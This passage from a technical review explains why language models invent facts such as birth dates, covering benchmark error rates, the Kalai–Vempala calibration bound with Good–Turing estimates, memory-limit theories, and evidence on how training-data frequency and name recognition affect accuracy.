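A model that always had to choose between eight equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better, but perplexity averages over every token, including commas and common words. Suppose a model raises its probability for the correct birth year in a 100-token passage from 0.05 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. If the year is one token, a perplexity of 7.6 would fall only to about 7.4.

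GPT-J 6B had a perplexity of 7.4 on Wikipedia text and OPT-66B had 7.6, so GPT-J was slightly better at predicting the text. On Wiki-FACTOR, however, OPT-66B scored 57.7% and GPT-J 53.5%.

To test whether FACTOR or perplexity was the better guide to accuracy in free writing, the researchers had the two models, GPT-J and OPT-66B, produce 1,200 continuations. Each model received the prefix and the start of the true sentence, up to the point where a false version differed from it, such as "After completing his term, he". Annotators then judged whether the continuation stated the tested fact correctly, contradicted it or did not mention it. More than half did not mention it, which supports the complaint that free text may miss the facts a researcher cares about. Among the relevant continuations, GPT-J stated the fact correctly in 24.8% and OPT-66B in 38.8%. This result favours FACTOR over perplexity,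 but the evidence is limited because it covers only two models.

The same check shows that passing the comparison is weak assurance that a model will write true text. When OPT-66B had scored the true sentence higher than the false one, 46.6% of its relevant continuations were true, compared with 4.6% when it had not. More than half were therefore false even after a pass. This can happen if, for example, a model gives the right year a probability of 0.10, three wrong years 0.05 each, and all other options a combined 0.75. The right year scores higher than each of the three wrong ones, but under random sampling the model will write it one time in ten.

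FACTOR also needs token probabilities, which were unavailable for ChatGPT when Min and colleagues ran their study, so it is easier to use with openly released models than with commercial assistants.

### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Newer models make far fewer errors on the old FActScore biography prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests with these prompts and with LongFact, whose prompts ask for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places. OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each response and used web browsing to mark them true, false or unsure. Two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, show the tested model's error rates with and without web access.

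| Prompts | GPT-5 thinking, search off | GPT-5 thinking, search on | o3, search off | o3, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts (LongFact) | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Objects (LongFact) | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Biographies had the highest error rate in every column, and search helped most with them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports slightly different biography rates with search off and high reasoning effort: 2.8% for GPT-5, 23.5% for o3 and 38.7% for o4-mini. Progress was uneven, since GPT-4.1, which does not use extended reasoning, had a rate of only 6.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's 58.3% from 2023, because that test counted every claim Wikipedia did not support, while OpenAI counts claims found to be incorrect.

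GPT-5 thinking made errors more often on prompts typical of everyday ChatGPT use, with browsing on, than on any of those test sets. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims were incorrect for GPT-5 thinking and 12.7% for o3. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on 75% of claims in this test. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did, but with error rates this low, even a few wrong verdicts can matter.

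The closest match to encyclopedia continuation is *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), an experiment in which gpt-5-mini wrote roughly a million whole articles from memory, without web search. The first article was about the engineer Vannevar Bush, and the links in each new article supplied further subjects. Another model extracted up to ten claims per article and compared them with Wikipedia. Wikipedia covered 567 of 1,000 randomly sampled subjects. For those 567, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%.

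The apparent error rate depends almost entirely on how one counts claims that are neither supported nor refuted. FActScore's rule counts them against the model, which gives a score of 68.4%. Saeed and Razniewski's own precision measure leaves them out and gives 97.1%. The supported share fell from 94.0% for subjects one link from the model's starting point to 56.0% for those six links away, while the refuted share never rose above 2%. The researchers conclude that the problem is coverage, not hallucination. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a follow-up, uses the phrase "silence, not error" for the same conclusion.

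The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Wikipedia can refute a wrong birth date only if it gives the right one or something incompatible with the wrong one. Wikipedia has no article about Ivo Tarnbeck, so if gpt-5-mini wrote a full one, every invented appearance and goal would be unverifiable. The same goes for many small details about obscure people who do exist. Some unverifiable claims are surely true, as the one about the Wardere memoir was, but in the older ChatGPT sample most had no support even on the wider web. For the subjects Wikipedia covers, the share of false claims could therefore be from about 1% to about 32%, assuming the judging model's verdicts were right. Its "refuted" verdicts were the least reliable. In a sample with 33 claims under each label, a human reviewer counted only 24 refuted claims.

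### Differences between fields

Rates for particular fields measure different things. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues asked models questions and follow-ups in four fields and had them cite sources for their factual claims. A claim failed if the cited source did not exist or did not support it. For code, where citations are rare, the rate is instead the share of responses that contain at least one invented package, function or similar element.

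| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Claude Opus 4.5, search on | GPT-5.2 thinking, search off | GPT-5.2 thinking, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

The 85.6% includes correct medical statements with the wrong guideline attached, so it is not the share of statements that were false. Citing from memory is also much harder than stating a well-known fact. The failures came more from unsupported content than from invented titles. On research questions without search, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference, and 83.9% had content that the cited source did not support. With search, those figures fell to 7.0% and 29.5%. Search is clearly good at finding a real paper, but less good at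 making the model's details match what the paper reports.

The rate of invented references also varies by subject. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that 26.6% of references were invented in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. The paper links this ranking to how much of each field's literature is likely to be in training data. That fits the FActScore result for rare people, but fields also differ in other ways, such as how they publish.

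The available numbers for chemistry are less direct. *IUQ* (2026) describes LongFact as 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, including chemistry, but OpenAI's figures combine the topics. In *PHRBench* (2026), 18 models averaged 23.0% accuracy on chemistry questions and 57.2% on biomedical ones. The chemistry questions may have been harder, and a wrong answer to one can come from faulty reasoning rather than an invented detail, such as a melting point.

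None of these tests gives a separate rate for sport. The biographies include athletes, such as Eric Hacker, but the rate for biographies combines match statistics with easier details such as nationality. Models may be especially prone to errors with dates. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), which uses real conversations, reports a hallucination rate of 60% for questions about dates and calendars, against 36.4% for medicine and health and 33.3% for science. But many of those date questions may require calendar arithmetic, which is a different skill from recalling a player's birth date.

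## Why facts without a pattern are guessed

A language model can give false birth dates even if every sentence in its training text is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves this for a simplified setting without prompts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models that respond to a prompt and can decline to answer. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

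The argument has four premises. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. Many of these facts appear once in the training text, or never. Training a base model to predict text pushes it towards calibration, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur. Finally, where a text calls for a fact, writers usually supply one and seldom admit that they don't know it. A model that imitates such text well will therefore supply dates for people whose dates it has never seen, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

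### Facts that no rule determines

Kalai and Vempala's example of an arbitrary fact is a post about what somebody ate for lunch, where, when and why. A phone keyboard that uses word probabilities to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" works as intended, but a program that writes whole posts like this from the same probabilities will mostly describe lunches that never happened. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors in facts that follow from a rule, such as the results of arithmetic.

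In the 2025 version, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of equally likely options and independently of the other prompts. The training text contains either the correct answer or "I don't know", never a wrong answer. Birthdays fit this description well. There are 365 options, ignoring 29 February, and knowing a thousand other players' birthdays does not help predict the next one.

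### Estimating the unseen from what appears once

The Good–Turing method estimates how much a training text leaves out by counting the things that appear in it exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Suppose a small training text contains ten statements of footballers' birthdays. Four are about Adams, three are about Baker, and Cole, Diaz and Evans have one each. If we pick one of the ten at random and treat it as the latest to arrive, there is a 3 in 10 chance that its player doesn't appear in the other nine, because this happens only with Cole, Diaz or Evans. An eleventh statement from the same source should therefore be about a new player roughly 30% of the time.

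The probability that the next example is something new is called the missing mass. The estimate works because of a near-coincidence between two formulas. If a fact has probability q of turning up in any one example, its expected contributions after N independent examples are:

to the missing mass: q × (1 − q)ᴺ

to the share of examples that are one-offs: q × (1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹

A fact's contributions to the two totals differ only by one factor of (1 − q), which is close to 1 for a rare fact. Common facts contribute almost nothing to either total. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* puts the expected gap between the totals at no more than 1/N. The gap can be larger in a particular sample by chance, but it also shrinks as N grows.

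Kalai and colleagues use a version of this estimate called the singleton rate:

sr = number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data ÷ N

Here N is the total number of training examples, including those answered "I don't know", so the singleton rate is a share of examples, not of facts. In the football sample, three of the five players (60%) appear once, but sr is 3/10. The 2025 paper's introduction is looser, stating that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The theorem itself uses the share of examples and weights each person by how often prompts about them come up.

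The looser wording also makes it easy to miss that the model may have memorized every one-off fact. The unavoidable errors in the theorem concern people who are missing from the training data altogether, and singletons matter because their number indicates how many such people there are.

### What calibration requires

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, because someone who announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would also be calibrated.

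Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information instead of tokens, because the same fact can appear in many wordings. They note that old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were calibrated word by word but mostly wrote gibberish.

The 2025 theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, measured at a single threshold. For birthdays the threshold is 1/364, or one divided by the number of wrong answers. Call an answer "favoured" if the model gives it a higher probability than that. Then

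δ = | share of the model's own answers that are favoured − share of training answers that are favoured |

If 90% of the answers a model writes are favoured, but only 80% of the answers in the training data are, the model is overconfident by δ = 0.1.

Pretraining tends to remove such a gap. It aims to minimize the average of −log(probability) over the training text. Multiplying the probabilities of all favoured answers by a number s, then rescaling everything to add up to 1, changes this average. At s = 1, its rate of change with respect to s equals the difference inside the bars above. In the example, that difference is +0.1, so making the model slightly less confident would reduce the average. If the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, δ should be close to 0 once training reaches a point where small adjustments no longer help.

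OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, provide some direct evidence for this. They show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. But the charts cover multiple-choice questions with four options, so they are weaker evidence about a date in the middle of an article.

### From judging statements to writing them

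To get from calibration to an error rate, Kalai and colleagues compare writing answers with an apparently easier job, which is judging whether a given answer is valid. Half of the test items are true examples from the training distribution, and the other half are wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge: it accepts an answer if it favours it in the sense above, and otherwise rejects it. The researchers prove that

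err ≥ 2 × (share of wrong verdicts) − (most valid answers to any prompt ÷ fewest wrong answers to any prompt) − δ

where err is the probability that the model writes a wrong answer.

Both kinds of wrong verdict lead to false text. If the judge accepts a false date, the model gives that date a probability above 1/364 and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects many true dates, a good part of the training text consists of answers to which the model gives a low probability. A calibrated model must then write low-probability answers about as often as the training text contains them. So few of these answers are valid that nearly all of their combined probability goes to false ones. The factor of 2 arises because true and false dates each make up only half of the test.

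When an arbitrary fact is missing from the training data, the judge can do no better than a coin toss. Suppose the fact is a person's birthday. The model has no information about it, so the proof in the supplement treats the date as if it were picked at random after training. If the judge accepts 100 of the 365 dates for this person, it will wrongly reject the true date with probability 265/365 and wrongly accept a random false date with probability 100/365. The average of the two is one half, however many dates the judge accepts.

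Twice one half is 1, so each missing person counts in full towards the error rate. The sum of these contributions over everyone missing is the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

### The bound for birthdays

The resulting theorem holds for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

| Symbol | Meaning | Birthday example |
|---|---|---|
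| err | Probability that the model writes a wrong answer, on prompts that come up as often as in training | To be worked out |
| sr | Singleton rate, as a share of training examples | 0.2 |
| min\|E\| | Number of wrong answers to the prompt that has the fewest | 364 |
| N | Number of training examples | 100 million |
| ln N | Natural logarithm of N | 18.42 |
| δ | Calibration gap at the threshold 1/min\|E\| | Left open |

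The 2 in the second term is the number of valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The third term allows for an unlucky sample. Its 35 is a rounded-up figure that comes from asking for 99% certainty. With the numbers filled in:

err ≥ 0.2 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 − δ

err ≥ 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore write a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. The 20% is an illustration by Kalai and colleagues, not a measurement of real training text. The guaranteed minimum also depends on N. It falls to about 8% with 1 million examples, and with 10,000 the allowance for bad luck is so large that the theorem guarantees no minimum at all.

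The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method that memorizes every answer it has seen. For an unseen person, it answers "I don't know" as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates at random. In the birthday example, this method is wrong at most about 20.1% of the time. Under the theory, a good base model should behave roughly the same way, recalling the answers it can and otherwise guessing in the right format.

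### Where the premises are weaker

Birthdays are an unusually pure case. A footballer's name and nationality make some birthplaces likelier than others, so the assumption that all unseen answers are equally plausible fails for many slots in an article. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, work out what happens then. They show that a model which ventures into plausible but unseen statements will produce true and false ones in the ratio

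probability that such a statement is true ÷ probability that it is false

If a guess at an unseen player's birthplace has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, the model will write about nine false birthplaces for every correct one. Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted a proposal as correct only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on more one-off facts consistently made more correct discoveries. The tendency to go beyond the training text, which produces invented details, can therefore also produce true ones if the subject has enough structure to guide the guesses, but a match record has very little.

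How many facts appear only once in training text depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about lunches might be one-offs. They expect few references to published papers to appear only once, because authors list their papers on web pages and several indexes copy them. The statistics also shouldn't force a base model to invent the capitals of countries, which appear many times in training text.

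Repetitions of a fact are hard to count because the same fact can be worded in different ways. The 2025 theorem assumes that there is only one way to write each fact. Real text may give a birthday as "14 March 1991" in one place and "turned 30 last March" in another, and counting exact strings would treat a fact stated five times in different words as five facts stated once each. Uzunoglu and colleagues avoid this by counting paraphrases as one statement, as Kalai and Vempala's definition also does. This is sensible in theory but hard to do for billions of web pages. A model also may not learn as much from five wordings that only imply a date as from five plain statements of it.

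Copying causes the opposite problem. The Good–Turing estimate assumes that training examples are independent of each other. If every fact on the web were copied to at least one other site, the training data could contain no singletons and still leave out most of the world's minor footballers. The singleton rate would be 0 and the theorem would not guarantee any errors, even though the model would still have many gaps to fill. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contains duplicates. Developers remove many of them, which improves the estimate, but a measured singleton rate may still not reflect how much is missing.

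The premise that writers seldom admit ignorance is the least tested. Kalai and Vempala only remark in a footnote that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely when the training data has no such retractions. This is plausible for encyclopedia articles, since editors usually leave out a birth date they cannot find rather than say it is unknown. For medieval people, however, they often write "c. 1350" or note that the date is unknown, and a model can learn to do the same. The theorem does not require admissions to be rare. If the training text included admissions of ignorance about a fifth of the people in question, a calibrated model would admit ignorance about roughly a fifth of the unseen ones and guess for the rest. This is why Kalai and colleagues do not expect cleaner training text with added admissions of ignorance to solve the problem.

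### Whether the prefix is to blame

Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting the model to the distribution of language. They reject the explanation that the prefix is to blame because text such as "Adam Kalai was born on" leaves a model that lacks the date with no good way to continue. Any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token predictions, so writing one token at a time matters no more, statistically, than the fact that people speak one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala's original proof doesn't involve a prompt.

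Kalai and Vempala are right that a model can invent facts without being given a prefix. A base model trained on Wikipedia would write "(born" by itself about as often as Wikipedia does, and would then have to supply a date. But a prefix can still make invention more likely in a particular case, as "(born" does by making the date hard to leave out. Their theorem also covers only prompts that come up as they do in training. "Ivo Tarnbeck (born" does not, because real articles are rarely about people who don't exist. They treat made-up subjects as a separate cause of error, and expect them to add to the rate the theorem predicts.

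### Models that make no errors

Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't imply that all language models have to invent things, though the word "must" in their paper's title can give that impression. A program that always answered "I don't know" would never make an error, and neither would one that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator and declined everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, includes the claim that hallucinations are inevitable in its list of misconceptions.

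Such a program cannot be calibrated. Setting err to 0 in the birthday example gives δ ≥ 0.18, so the model's answers must differ markedly from the training text in how often they are definite. This is no loss for an assistant. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues say that models should be poorly calibrated in this sense after post-training. They attribute the remaining errors largely to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

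Giving up calibration is not enough by itself, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop that premise and ask only whether a model puts any probability on statements outside its training data. If it does, and if nothing distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, then most of that probability will almost always be on false ones. Suppose that there are at most a million true statements and a billion unseen ones. Their formula then gives

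share of the unseen probability that is on false statements ≥ 1 − 1,000,000/(0.01 × 1,000,000,000) = 0.9

with 99% certainty. A model could spread its bets or stake everything on one statement, and it would fail either way. Kalai and Vempala had already noted that a model which gives every string some probability will err occasionally, so the useful part of this result is the rate. It means that a miscalibrated model makes fewer errors only if it writes fewer new statements. An overconfident guesser who always says "14 March" is as badly off as one who varies the date.

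A model that never goes beyond its training data leaves out valid text. Kalai and colleagues summarize proofs by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan of a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and covering the full range of valid output. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its examples will either produce some invalid text or suffer "mode collapse", where it produces only part of what would be valid. The proofs concern a learner that sees only valid examples and has to work out where the valid ones end, and they do not depend on counts of rare facts. An encyclopedia model might restrict itself to a few well-known players and safe sentence patterns. It would then write nothing false, but it would also leave out many true things.

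### Experiments with one-off facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They started with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 statements about films, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of statements that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

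The error rate rose with the share of one-off facts, as the theory predicts, but only half as steeply as a reader of the bound might expect. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose with the share of one-off facts. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model and data, so they treat the formula as a guide to which factors matter, not as a way to calculate error rates.

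They then fine-tuned four older language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on made-up biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, in one of several wordings. Again, the models made fewer false statements when fewer of the biographies appeared only once.

In one experiment, researchers deliberately made calibration worse. About 28% of the examples in the training set appeared only once, and the researchers repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. The smallest T5 model then wrote about 40% fewer false statements. This fits the theory, in which the rate of false statements can fall below the singleton rate only if δ, the miscalibration, increases. The result also counts against the common practice of removing every duplicate from training data.

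However, the 40% is less encouraging than it looks for someone continuing an encyclopedia article. The GPT-2 models match that task more closely, and late repetition made both of them worse. Repetition at the start of training helped them, but only by 8–10%. More importantly, the researchers measured false statements in text that the models wrote without a prompt, so a model could improve by writing more often about the people it had seen repeatedly. It can't do that when the text it must continue is about a particular person. Miao and Kearns also tested the models with prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is", which are much closer to an article's opening. On that test, the T5 model's error rate stayed roughly level after the repetition, while with ordinary training it kept slowly falling.

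### When memory is the limit

None of this explains why models invent references to papers that the web mentions many times. Kalai and Vempala suspected that models lack the capacity to store all these references. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) has since proved that a shortage of memory is enough to make a model accept false statements with high confidence, even if it saw every true one in training.

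They treat a model's knowledge as a list of true statements hidden among a vastly larger number of plausible false ones. The model has to give each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be on the list, but it has too little memory to store the list exactly. One might expect the best use of limited memory to be forgetting some facts, or giving uncertain scores to the hard cases. Guo and Li show that neither is optimal under the usual training objective, which punishes confident mistakes severely. The best strategy gives every true statement the same high score. It gives most false statements a score of 0, and gives the rest exactly the same high score as the true ones. The share of false statements in this last group depends only on memory:

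share of false statements accepted as true = 1 ÷ 2ᵇ

where b is the number of bits of memory per true fact. The formula holds when true statements are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones.

Suppose that 10,000 of the 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers are real identifiers, and that a model has 10 bits of memory for each. It will then accept 1 in 1,024 of the false numbers, which is nearly 10 billion. Each extra bit halves that total, but there are so many false numbers that even with 30 bits per identifier the model would accept about 9,300 of them, almost as many as there are real ones.

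No confidence threshold can separate the false statements a model accepts from the true ones, because their scores are identical. Unless the model gets more memory, a stricter rule can make it accept fewer false statements only by making it reject true ones too. Consulting an outside source avoids the problem because the model no longer has to store the facts.

The two theories start from quite different assumptions:

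| | Kalai and colleagues | Guo and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Are true facts missing from training? | Yes, and they cause the errors | No, or else they count as false |
| Is memory limited? | No | Yes |
| Does the result need calibration? | Yes | No |
| What does training provide? | True answers and admissions of ignorance | Statements labelled true or false |
| What does the model do? | Writes an answer | Scores a statement |

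Guo and Li tested their prediction by training small networks to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some false strings did score as high as the true ones. When they put more weight on recognizing true strings, the networks also accepted more false ones. They then fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion parameters on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In both cases, the relation between memory and errors came within 14–22% of the theoretical optimum. The model's earlier training helped it learn faster but did not noticeably improve that relation, even for the ISBNs.

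These experiments tested recognition, which is a different task from writing an article. Pretraining text also has no labels marking statements as false, so an ordinary base model has less help than Guo and Li's models had. How much memory a large model uses for minor footballers is also unknown. Guo and Li argue that it may be far less than the number of parameters suggests, because grammar and reasoning compete for the same space and do more to improve next-token prediction. If so, a model could have read a real player's birth date several times and still be unable to tell it from a false one.

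## How well the model knows the subject

A language model's chance of giving a real footballer's birth date correctly depends partly on how often its training text stated the date, whether it recognizes the player's name, and whether it can retrieve the date when writing. These conditions often occur together because a famous player's name and birth date both appear in many places, but a model can meet one without meeting the others. For example, it may recognize a famous manager but have learned nothing about the 31 matches he once played for a third-division club. It may also fail to write a date unaided but pick the right one from a list.

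### How often training text states a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to trivia questions with the models' training text. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its main subject and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these documents using a program that linked the names in 2.1 terabytes of text to database entries.

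The researchers counted a document as relevant if it mentioned the names in both the question and the answer, even if it didn't state the fact connecting them. They read one relevant document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information. The number of relevant documents was still a good guide to accuracy. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

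The number of documents that mentioned a question's subject predicted accuracy less well than the number that mentioned the subject and answer together. When fewer than five documents contained both, the number mentioning the subject did not predict accuracy. So a model may have processed a footballer's name thousands of times without learning a birthplace that hardly any of those texts give.

To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full body of text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full text. It changed little on questions that had few, which the first model had mostly got wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so the second model was slightly worse in general,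 but this is unlikely to account for the whole drop.

Companies seldom publish their training text, so other researchers have used a subject's popularity to estimate how often it appears there. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, and measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Two much smaller models, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000, so greater size mainly helped with popular subjects.

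Even these low scores probably overstate what the models had learned about obscure subjects. They did well on questions about a subject's country regardless of popularity, because names often give a clue. When asked about a colour, they tended to answer "red". Accuracy was lower on questions about occupations, authors and film directors, and it rose clearly with popularity in the larger models.

Whole biographies follow the same pattern, with FActScore results falling steeply for rarely mentioned people. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that good accuracy on rare facts might take a quadrillion parameters, assuming the same trend continued. OpenAI's much lower error rates for GPT-5 suggest that this forecast was too pessimistic about invented details, though the model may have made fewer errors because it remembered more, claimed less, or both.

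Rarity still matters a great deal in newer models. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 research papers and asked for the authors. They used citations as a measure of how often training text was likely to mention a paper. As a check, they searched two large public collections of training text, where the least cited papers hardly appeared and highly cited ones appeared much more often. They defined the error rate for a paper as

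(invented names + missed authors) ÷ (correct names + invented names + missed authors)

If a paper has four authors and a model names two of them plus two other people, the error rate is (2 + 2) ÷ (2 + 2 + 2), or 67%.

For papers with at most two citations, the average error rate exceeded 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36.4% for GPT-4o, 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the researchers adjusted for field, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about 35%, which would lower a 50% error rate to about 39%.

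The test prompt required a list of names and gave the model no way to decline, so an assistant that could say "I don't know" might invent fewer authors. A prefix ending in "(born" similarly calls for a date without giving the model a way to decline.

### When facts and confident errors appear

In experiments with fictional people, Zucchet and colleagues could follow what happens inside a model as it learns, something that counts of documents and citations do not reveal. At first, their models relied only on how common each value was, which would have remained the best strategy for a person who never appeared in training.

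As soon as the models began to learn facts about the people in their training text, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about people who were not in it. They were less confident about these people than about those in the training text, but still more confident than they should have been.

The size of the error shows the difference between ignorance and false confidence. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays has an error of 8.5 bits. Suppose that it instead gives one wrong day a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest among the other 364 days. The right day then has a probability of 0.1/364, or about 0.00027, and the error rises to

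−log₂(0.1/364) ≈ 11.8 bits

This model does worse than one that has learned nothing about individuals.

The training text is one likely reason. Every person named in it appeared many times, so late in training nothing penalized the model for being confident about an unfamiliar name. Real text constantly introduces new names, which should teach a model more caution. The result is therefore compatible with Kalai and colleagues' calibration argument, which covers only prompts that follow the same distribution as the training text.

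In further experiments, Zucchet and colleagues made some people more common than others. They ranked the people and set the probability that a biography was about the person at rank k in proportion to

1/kᵅ

At α = 0 everyone appears equally often, and at α = 1 the first person appears 100 times as often as the hundredth. A moderately uneven distribution shortened the plateau before the models learned individual facts, apparently because a few frequent people were enough to teach them how to connect a name with its details. After that, an even distribution worked better, because the rarest people slowed overall progress. Training on a subset of people first and on everyone afterwards gave the best results. By analogy, text about famous footballers may help a model learn to connect names with details, but the model still needs enough text about a minor player to learn his birth date.

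Adding people after training was harder. When the researchers trained a finished model on new biographies, its accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped it recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention showed a similar drop. The damage therefore seems to occur mainly in the feed-forward layers, which store most of the associations between names and facts.

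### Facts attached to the wrong person

A model can link a fact to the wrong name even when the fact appears often enough in its training text. Developers often cut long documents into chunks because memory is limited, and Lee and colleagues traced part of the problem to this practice. For example, a sentence in Barack Obama's Wikipedia article says that he was previously a US senator from Illinois, but calls him only "He". A chunk that starts there may never mention Obama by name.

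When a chunk of training text leaves out its subject's name, the model still learns to predict the words in that chunk and may link them to whatever names do appear. For example, a fragment of an article about a footballer might say that "he" made 64 appearances and name only his manager. The model could then learn to associate the 64 appearances with the manager.

To reduce these errors, Lee and colleagues placed the title of the Wikipedia article in front of each of its sentences, a method they called TopicPrefix. They continued training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on Wikipedia, with and without the added titles. They then gave each version true sentences to continue and measured its named-entity error rate, the share of names and similar items in a continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. They also used a stricter measure, the share of continuations that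 a Wikipedia sentence directly supported.

| Further training | Named-entity errors, nucleus sampling | Named-entity errors, less random sampling | Supported continuations, less random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 42.1% | 10.1% |
| Plain Wikipedia | 52.5% | 42.7% | 7.1% |
| Wikipedia with titles | 34.4% | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Wikipedia with titles, second half of sentences only | 31.6% | 23.6% | 17.4% |

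More training on plain Wikipedia hardly changed the named-entity errors, so reliable text alone was not enough. Adding article titles cut these errors by about a third, but when sampling was less random, the share of supported continuations was still lower than before any further training. The titles may explain part of this mismatch. A model that repeats the subject's name more often will make fewer named-entity errors, since that name is always in the article, but it won't necessarily say anything true about the subject.

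The last row is more convincing because both measures improved. For this version, the researchers ignored prediction errors in the first half of each sentence to concentrate training on the second half, where the specific fact usually comes. The combined method also reduced a 530-billion-parameter model's named-entity errors under nucleus sampling from 33.3% to 18.3%. Newer models can process much longer stretches of text, so cut-up articles may cause fewer mix-ups today.

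### Recognizing a name

A model's internal activity differs between familiar and unfamiliar names before it writes anything about the person. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. A feature is a direction in the space of these lists that tends to correspond to something people can recognize, such as positive sentiment. To find features, researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.

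Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and repeated their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. If a model got at least two facts about a subject right, they labelled the subject known. If it got everything wrong, they labelled it unknown, and they left out the cases in between. They then looked at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

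separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

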